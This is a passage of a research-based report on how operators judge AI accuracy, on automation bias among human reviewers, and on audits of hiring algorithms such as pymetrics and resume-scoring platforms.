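Operators also form beliefs by trying a model on a few cases. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from the answers they see. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again about the first. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 fields and tasks, including law, maths and moral reasoning.

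For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. A right answer about a television comedy, for instance, didn't affect what they expected in arithmetic. When people did generalise, they tended to do so in ways that would make sense if the model were a person. For example, participants who saw a correct calculation in economics became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2 70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong.

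This can make a stronger model do worse in practice. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic. A stronger model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the stronger model solve multivariable problems may reasonably conclude that it can do all of maths, including single-variable calculus.

Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and count each right answer as a gain of 1. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The user gives the second model all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model is the better choice if each wrong answer is a loss of less than 1. If each wrong answer is a loss of 3, the first model is worth 100 and the second is worth 200 − 300 = −100.

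Vafa and colleagues express the cost of errors as a threshold. If a wrong answer costs nine times what a right one is worth, a sensible user should rely on the model only when the chance of success is at least 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. The researchers then scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. Expectations score well if people are confident about the questions a model gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong, and the second part counts for more as the threshold rises. The table shows four of the eight:

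| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold and last at 99%, where the much weaker Alpaca ranked first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when errors have serious consequences. GPT-4's lead at 50% is large, but the first and last scores at 99% differ by only 0.013. The researchers estimated each score from 500 random pairs of questions, so that difference may be partly noise.

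Perhaps the more important result is that the scores at the 99% threshold are low for every model. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people would, on average, give the model roughly a 60% chance of getting those questions right. People failed to anticipate errors from both weak and strong models.

These expectations are estimates from a small language model, which the researchers trained on the survey answers to predict what people would believe about other questions. Survey participants saw only one earlier answer, did not know which model had given it, and never had to decide whether to deploy a system. An employer who runs a trial on 200 varied applications should be able to judge a model's reliability better than someone who has seen a single answer.

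### What a benchmark score leaves out

Many operators look up a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, instead of running their own trial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a score of 97%, which may make the model sound reliable for that kind of task, can leave out a lot.

Researchers at Google wrote 136 simple questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all. Some ask the model to count the mugs in a picture or sort a list. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models and calculated two scores. The single-try score is the usual benchmark score, the share of answers that are right. The consistency score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four versions of a question four times.

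The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged only 86%. Both figures also depend on how much reasoning the operator pays for, as these five models, not all of them among the best, show:

| Model | Single try, highest effort | Consistency, highest effort | Single try, low effort | Consistency, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 94.9% | 74.3% |
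| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 96.9% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 90.9% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 91.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% | 79.3% | 35.3% |

An operator who reads a published score for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest setting and then runs 100,000 cases at the cheapest one could get results that don't match the score. With Gemini 4 Neon, the cheaper setting would have made almost no difference on these questions.

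A system that makes one simple judgment per case and is right 97% of the time makes about 3,000 mistakes in 100,000 cases, however those mistakes are distributed. A consistency score of 86% therefore does not mean that 14% of its decisions would be wrong. Consistency matters more when a decision depends on many judgments. A benefit claim might require the model to read 16 entries on a set of payslips, and misreading one could cause a wrong denial. If errors were independent, a model that reads each entry correctly 97% of the time would read all 16 correctly in about 61% of claims (0.97^16).

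The best models did better than 61% on the benchmark because their errors were not independent, and they tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and running a case again would not reveal those errors.

The benchmark overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misperceiving an image. Such errors matter little to an employer that screens plain text, but they matter more to an agency that receives photographs of handwritten forms, since reading text in images was among the models' weakest areas.

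People working alone without a calculator got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models. Nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times out of 16, so there is no human consistency score to compare with the models'.

People and models also do badly on different types of question. In the larger pool of questions from which the researchers chose the final set, people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone how they interpret benchmark scores, so it is unknown how many operators read too much into them.

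### Trusting a model too little

The same habit of generalising from one answer can also make people distrust a model too much. From survey answers, Vafa and colleagues estimated that people have a 46% chance of changing their expectations after seeing a model make a mistake, compared with 32% after seeing it succeed. Reacting more to mistakes can be sensible, because a mistake is more informative if you expected a right answer. But people also tended to infer from a failure on an easy question that the model would fail harder ones. A manager who sees a model miscount the pages of an application may conclude that it can't judge the applicant's experience, although the two abilities may be largely unrelated.

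Whether distrust of a model is excessive also depends on how well people do the same task. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) gathers evidence that human examiners are often unreliable. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. In another study, 28 people marked computing students' work with the same guide, and their agreement was close to zero. Human markers agreed much better on the school essays described earlier, so no single figure describes how reliable human marking is.

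The paper proposes a system for exams run by language models, so its writers have a reason to stress the faults of human examiners. Their evidence doesn't measure what schools believe, so it doesn't show that schools distrust such systems too much. It does mean that before a college rejects a model for changing one result in 25, it should check how many results would change if it swapped its examiners.

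### What surveys of operators can add

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public answering quiz questions online. There is much less evidence about recruiters, caseworkers, teachers and officials. The SHRM and Resume Genius figures on AI in hiring show how many organisations use it, not how often respondents think it is wrong. Most of SHRM's respondents had no formal measurement to base such an opinion on.

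Most employers in *Hidden Workers*, an older survey, believed that their own hiring process shut out qualified candidates, yet they seem to have kept their filters. Correcting an operator's beliefs may therefore not be enough if changing the system costs money or leaves recruiters with more applications to read.

The organisation behind a survey can influence the questions and the choice of respondents. The human resources professionals on SHRM's panel may know more about official software than about a recruiter's private use of a chatbot. Resume Genius has a commercial interest in high figures, because people have more reason to buy its tools if they think software will read their applications.

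Survey answers about whether people check a model's output are especially hard to interpret. A recruiter who glances at each recommendation for five seconds and one who spends five minutes on the file could both truthfully say they review the output. Records of how long they had each file open and how often they changed the decision would be more informative.

A survey can show that operators misjudge a system only if it also measures the system's accuracy. Suppose recruiters estimate that 5% of a model's rejections are mistakes, and experienced colleagues recheck 200 of the rejected applications without seeing the model's verdict. The recruiters have probably underestimated the error rate if their colleagues disagree with 30 of the rejections (15%), and overestimated it if they disagree with only 2 (1%).

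## Experiments on people who review a model's recommendations

An operator unsure of a model's accuracy can have a person check its recommendations before they take effect. In the earlier benefits example, the share of wrong denials that the reviewer reversed (40%) was a guess. Experiments can measure how many errors reviewers catch, because the researchers choose the recommendations and know which ones are wrong or biased.

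### Biased advice about job applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 jobs, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two came from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified. Names and club memberships indicated race. Other readers had already rated the four qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good.

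Participants who passed over the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could record which group each participant favoured. Each participant chose once without advice and three times with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system but were set by the researchers. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group, and severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured one group about as often as three real language models had favoured White candidates in a simulation.

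The table shows how often the advice favoured White candidates and how often participants did, as estimated from 1,526 scenarios.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
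| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severely favours the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants chose the two groups at about equal rates when they received no advice or neutral advice. Their choices closely matched moderately biased advice, and they followed severely biased advice 85% to 91% of the time.

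Following the advice didn't mean picking a worse candidate, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. A participant with four minutes could sensibly use the advice to break a tie, and two biased scenarios are too few for anyone to notice a pattern. The experiment shows that reviewers can pass on a model's bias, but it doesn't test whether they would catch a recommendation to interview someone unqualified, because the advice never included one. The participants were online workers, many with little or no hiring experience, and some were careless. The researchers excluded the 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios in which participants chose the unqualified candidate.

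Participants who thought little of the advice often followed it anyway. For well-paid jobs, those who called it poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when it severely favoured the other group. Among those who called the advice unimportant, choices shifted by an average of only 4 points when it was severely biased in line with racial stereotypes, recommending White candidates for well-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones, but by 49 points when an equally severe bias ran against those stereotypes. They may have resisted only the kind of bias they recognised, though this analysis was exploratory.

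### Errors with a known right answer

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as an example of automation bias. People were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when correcting took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. These findings don't show that extra effort made people less accurate.

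Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors in some of them. They randomly assigned some participants only to mark a figure as right or wrong, and others to type in the correct value as well whenever they marked one wrong. They then counted two kinds of mistake:

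undercorrection = wrong figures accepted ÷ all wrong figures

overcorrection = right figures rejected ÷ all right figures

Participants who had to type in a value accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. Similarly, if an agency makes reviewers write a justification for every reversal, fewer people might get a wrong denial reversed, even if the share of correct decisions stays the same.

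A week earlier, about 1,200 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. The sceptics were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result. Sceptics also had an advantage because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could easily cause more errors than it prevents.

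Participants caught some types of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure. At these rates, the reviewer at the hypothetical benefits agency would miss 648 of the 3,600 wrong denials if they all came from mistyped digits, and 2,484 if they all came from misapplied rules. A real caseworker should know the rules better than an online worker who has just read a short tutorial, but would also see far fewer errors per case, which may make it harder to stay alert.

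### More accurate advice and less careful reviewers

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested whether better advice makes reviewers less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and pick the candidates who were good at maths. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' maths skills, so he knew which candidates were good at maths. Some recruiters worked alone. Others got advice from an algorithm that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them how accurate their algorithm was.

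All three kinds of advice helped on average, and recruiters with the perfect algorithm did best. But recruiters with the 75% algorithm did better than those with the 85% one. They spent longer on each application and followed the advice less automatically. Their advantage was clear on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but weaker on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Most of the advantage came from experienced recruiters.

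Dell’Acqua explains the result with a model in which recruiters check an application only if the algorithm leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. Suppose recruiters check whenever the algorithm's answer has less than a 90% chance of being right, and checking always gives the right answer. Out of 100 applications, a weaker algorithm has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 and a 75% chance on each of the other 60, so it would get 83 right by itself. The recruiter accepts its answers on the first 40, two of which are wrong, and checks the other 60, so 98 decisions are right. A stronger algorithm has a 92% chance of being right on each of the 100. The recruiter checks none, so only 92 decisions are right.

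This depends on how good the recruiter's own checks are. If those checks were right only 80% of the time, the recruiter would get 86 decisions right with the weaker algorithm (38 + 48) and still 92 with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua used conventional prediction algorithms. He suggests designing tools that keep reviewers attentive, which doesn't have to mean making the tools less accurate.

Professional experience does not prevent the problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. The drop was smaller among the more experienced radiologists.

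### Errors of commission and omission

The radiologists made errors of commission, meaning they followed wrong advice despite evidence against it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes these from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. A caseworker makes an error of commission by denying a claim because the model flags the income as too high, although the payslip shows otherwise. An error of omission occurs when the caseworker misses an underpayment because the model didn't flag it.

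Most of the evidence above concerns errors of commission, because participants saw every case and usually had advice on it. Errors of omission may matter more at large scale, where reviewers often open only the cases a model selects.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians used a system that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, the cases in which a clinician misses a problem that is there. An operator who has a model abstain on doubtful cases should therefore check whether reviewers take an abstention as a sign that nothing is wrong.

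### Testing the remedies

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This matters for policymakers, who often propose explanations to help reviewers spot errors. A note that points to one line of a payslip could take little enough effort to check, but a paragraph about an applicant's "leadership potential" probably would not. Links to sources may help for the same reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources.

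Reviews that pool many experiments disagree about whether explanations from AI systems help people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered newer experiments with generative AI and found that people gained more from systems that gave explanations. The second finding comes from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them could account for the larger gain.

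Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, this and similar measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions studies in which such measures made automation bias worse. Reviewers who decide first must also read the whole file, so an operator who requires this for every case loses much of the time the model was supposed to save.

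Accountability can make decisions less accurate if reviewers worry about seeming to depend on the machine. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants judged images with the help of recommendations they knew to be 85% accurate. Those with reason to care how following the AI would make them look followed it 4.5 percentage points less often. When they overrode it, they were right only about 25% of the time, so their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, to 78.2%. Green notes that some official guidance treats a high rate of agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions. A reviewer who overrode more decisions just to look diligent could lose accuracy in the same way.

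Beck and colleagues tried to hold reviewers accountable for accuracy by offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants, and found no benefit. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked. However, Dell'Acqua paid all his recruiters up to $20 extra for accuracy, and those with the 85% algorithm still took less care.

The evidence on training is also discouraging. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before the screening task. Participants in this kind of test quickly sort words and pictures, and their reaction times are supposed to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. According to the University of Washington's summary, bias "dropped 13%" when participants took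 the test first.

The paper gives weaker support for that figure. For well-paid jobs, participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates, but for low-paid jobs they were about 13% less likely to favour Asian ones. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The figures also combine scenarios with and without advice, so they don't show that the test helped anyone resist a biased model's advice.

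In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, a warning about bias did not make professionals more cautious about following an algorithm's advice. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some got advice from an algorithm that took account of gender and nationality, along with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Others got advice from a version that ignored both. The two groups were equally likely to follow the advice.

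Participants had a financial reason to ignore the warning. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done at adding numbers or how much money the applicant had paid back. In the researchers' own tests, the biased hiring algorithm predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (91% against 85%). In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. However, Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference summary that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, only slightly more often than the half or so expected if they had chosen at random between two applicants.

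An operator could also plant errors to keep reviewers alert. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three right ones, but this made no difference to how well participants checked the next seven. Beck and colleagues don't mention giving any feedback on the first three, so participants may not have known they had missed anything. Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed would be a better test of this remedy.

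### When people and models do better together

A reviewer who misses many of a model's errors may still make better decisions with the model than without it. The two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues measure differences in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. In the 2024 review, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. In the 2026 review, which covers 420 papers, the corresponding figures are 0.53 and 0.35. AI agents did most of the searching and reading for the 2026 review, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

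The result depends on who is better at the task to begin with. In the 2024 review, when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One study in that review found both patterns with an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
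| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an agency whose model is already more accurate than its caseworkers will probably lose accuracy if it lets them overrule the model on any case, though it should still do better than with caseworkers alone. Dividing the work may be more promising than having a person redo it, because combinations in the 2026 review did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this too is only a comparison between experiments.

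*Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate.

Experiments on online workers may also overstate how prone reviewers are to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions are a clear exception.

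People who decide without advice are also biased and inconsistent. Wilson and colleagues' participants favoured neither group when they worked alone, but real employers have favoured one group over another in field experiments. Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals in their study about their preferences before showing them any applicants. Germans preferred German applicants, Italians preferred Italians, and 51% of all participants preferred men. Advice from the fair algorithm reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Human examiners can also differ enough in strictness to change who passes, as the British medical exams showed.

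Reviewers can bring their own biases into their corrections. Green cites studies of US courts in which judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same risk score.

### Can human oversight legitimise a faulty system?

Green thinks that requiring a human reviewer can do harm even if the reviewer is conscientious. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms, but he argues that most of the evidence contradicts this.

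He argues, in part, that the reviewer's task is harder than the original one. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to pick out its mistakes. Agencies also want the algorithm to apply rules consistently and the reviewer to make exceptions, but they rarely specify when an exception is justified.

He also argues that unreliable human review makes a faulty system look safe. An agency that doubts an algorithm's accuracy may adopt it anyway because a person has the final say, when it should improve or reject it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who chose neither the system nor the workload. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits.

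Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval before using the algorithm. He doesn't want agencies to let algorithms decide without reviewers.

One reply is that oversight fails mainly where agencies set it up badly. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know what to do and when, and control their own actions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that reviewers need to stay motivated, which depends on how their employer designs the job. Wilson and colleagues' participants could choose freely but had only four minutes and no way to learn how the system treated other applicants. Better conditions might well produce better results. Green accepts that some improvement is likely and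 considers having reviewers decide first a promising idea, but he doubts that design and training can solve the whole problem. He proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency, which seems reasonable because every remedy has had mixed results.

Green's claim about false security also needs more evidence. The policy documents and individual cases he cites show that officials use human review to defend algorithms, but not how many agencies would have rejected a system if they couldn't have promised a human reviewer.

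Others defend human involvement for reasons that don't depend on error rates. *Better together* (2025) calls it a normative and political choice that societies may keep making even if machines could do the overseeing. Job applicants seem to want it too. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), people comparing descriptions of hiring processes were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose one in which AI made suggestions and a human decided than one in which AI decided alone. A right to appeal, an option to avoid the AI and a bias audit each had a smaller effect. An employer might therefore keep a person in charge even if accuracy suffers slightly. But applicants who prefer a human decision presumably expect that person to read their file, and an employer can advertise human review without giving its recruiters time to read the files.

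## Studies of decision systems already in use

In most experiments on reviewers, nobody's job or income depended on the result. Some researchers have studied systems that employers and agencies use on real people, although outsiders rarely see the whole process.

### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani and colleagues, uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers, most of them large. The records cover 3,372,132 people, who sent 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

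The pymetrics system assessed job applicants through 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. It was not a language model and did not read résumés. For each client, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role and trained a program to distinguish them from the results of random people in its database. The program then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, the programs recommended 58% of applications.

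Bommasani and colleagues treat the other 42% as rejections, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all. That is plausible, but the records don't show whom the employers interviewed. In a study they cite of smaller hiring rounds, recruiters still shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time.

The researchers applied the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact to each position separately. They also required the gap to be statistically significant after correcting for the large number of positions tested. The table covers positions for which at least 30 applicants stated their race.

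| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to them | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Among Black applicants, 31% applied to positions with adverse impact, as did 19% of Asian applicants. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, reports these figures as 26% and 15%, but those are shares of applications, not people. If the programs had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions as often as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. The true number is probably higher, because only 40% of all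 applicants stated their race.

Stanford HAI's claim that such tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the data. Nobody recorded whom these employers would have picked without the games, and the researchers had no evidence on whether game scores predict performance at work. They note that adverse impact can justify an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

### How pooling hides a disparity

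Researchers from pymetrics had earlier combined the results for all positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues confirmed this, finding that across all positions the programs recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

An invented example with two jobs shows how the overall figure can look fine when one job has a serious problem:

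| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 640 of 800 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 1.08 |

Black applicants for the finance job do much worse than White applicants, yet Black applicants as a whole seem to do slightly better. This is because most of them applied for the warehouse job, which accepts most people. Stanford HAI describes another way overall figures can hide a disparity, in which a system favours Black applicants for warehouse work and disfavours them for finance, so the two gaps cancel out.

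Pooling can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the system recommends 80% of every group for the warehouse job and 50% of every group for the finance job. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants want the finance job, 800 of 1,000 White applicants want the warehouse job, and the rest want the other job, the system recommends 56% of Black applicants and 74% of White applicants overall. The ratio is 0.76, below the threshold, although the system recommends both groups at the same rate for each job.

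Averages hid disparities in a public employment service too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment systems, describes an audit by Galdón-Clavell of about 497,000 records from a partly automated, seven-stage process. Overall rates were similar between groups, but disparities appeared at particular salary levels, at particular ages and for some combinations of characteristics.

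A vendor's overall figures can therefore mislead an employer even if they are accurate. Clients of pymetrics had a second reason to think that selection for their own vacancies was unbiased, because the company tried to remove bias from each program before using it.

### Rejection from every position

Most people in the pymetrics records (84%) applied only once. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If every position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3% (0.42^4). Bommasani and colleagues calculated the expected rate more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate. However many applications people had sent, they were rejected for every position more often than this calculation predicted. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, about 21 (4%) were rejected for all ten.

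The way pymetrics reused game results probably explains some of this. It kept an applicant's results for 330 days and used them for any further applications, so one poor session could count against someone for most of a year. The researchers also found 42 programs in use at more than one company, though few people applied to two companies that used the same one.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a field experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if each company decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap in rejections at pymetrics may be typical of screening by a single vendor.

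That comparison doesn't show how much of the overlap in the pymetrics records came from sharing a vendor. The economists had made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, so none of them was a weak candidate everywhere. Real applicants differ in quality, which could account for some of the overlap.

People who were rejected everywhere they applied might have done better elsewhere. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its programs on a random sample of applicants, and got usable results for 939. Each received a recommendation from at least 52 programs. Because people don't apply for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated applicants who applied only to positions linked to their own by shared applicants. These simulated applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. A recommendation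 meant only that a recruiter might consider them.

### How far the pymetrics results apply to language models

The arithmetic of pooling results across jobs is the same for any screening system, so an employer that uses a language model should also check each job separately. The study's percentages may not apply to language models, because they come from game scores and nearly all the data predate ChatGPT.

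Language models could either increase or reduce the overlap in rejections. An applicant can rewrite a résumé between applications, and a model may score the same résumé differently on another day, both of which would make repeated rejection less likely. But employers who use an off-the-shelf language model may all be using the same one, whereas pymetrics trained its programs on each client's own employees. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies tend to misjudge the same résumés.

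### Identical résumés on two recruitment platforms

Outsiders can also test a product by signing up as customers. The British charity Privacy International did this in early 2026 with two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and described the tests in *Humanless Resources?*, published that July. Both platforms score applicants automatically, and Talenteria did so with OpenAI language models from the GPT-4 generation.

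Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a test in which two of the charity's staff acted as applicants, one for a legal officer's job and one for a technologist's. The charity posted each job ten times on each platform, with the same description, and sent the same résumé to all ten listings. It then repeated this with a résumé that ChatGPT had written for the same person.

| Test with identical input | Lowest score | Highest score |
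|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer, own résumé | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist, own résumé | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist, ChatGPT résumé | 4.4 out of 10 | 4.57 out of 10 |
| Manatal, technologist, ChatGPT résumé | 55% | 78% |
| Talenteria, legal officer, AI video interview with scripted answers | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |

Some scores were steadier. On Manatal, eight of the ten copies of the technologist's own résumé scored 28%. But a spread of 1.73 points can decide an application. When Privacy International set a pass mark of 6 on Talenteria, two legal officer applications scored below it and others with the same résumé scored above it. The automatic sorting was also unreliable, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 while letting others with the same score through.

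The ChatGPT résumés scored higher on both platforms, even though they left out the names of employers and universities and had unfilled placeholders for the degree. On Talenteria, the technologist's ChatGPT résumé never scored below 4.4, while the human-written one never scored above 3.3. The 3.67-point gap that Privacy International also reports exaggerates the typical gap, because it compares the highest score for a ChatGPT résumé with the lowest for a human-written one.

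The ChatGPT résumés may have done better because they repeated the job listing's words or contained more information, so these results don't prove that the platforms prefer text written by AI. The staff had pasted the whole listing into ChatGPT, while their own résumés listed only education and jobs. In its reply to the charity, Talenteria (2026) denied favouring AI-written résumés but agreed that one closely tailored to the listing may seem a better match. Whatever the cause, the difference is a validity problem for an employer, because both résumés described the same person.

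In another test, Privacy International asked technologists which coding languages they knew and entered "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. An applicant who listed C++, Python, JavaScript and several others got one star out of four because Java and C# were missing. A recruiter might have meant the list as examples, but the system treated it as a set of requirements. Talenteria replied that such questions are for strict conditions, such as a licence or permission to work in a country, but Privacy International saw no such guidance on the page where it set up the question.

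The ten repeats show that identical résumés can get different scores, but the test covered only two people and two jobs, so it can't show how often this changes a real applicant's result. The charity used free trials and didn't ask recruiters to score the same résumés. Talenteria points out that people may also judge the same résumé differently at different times.

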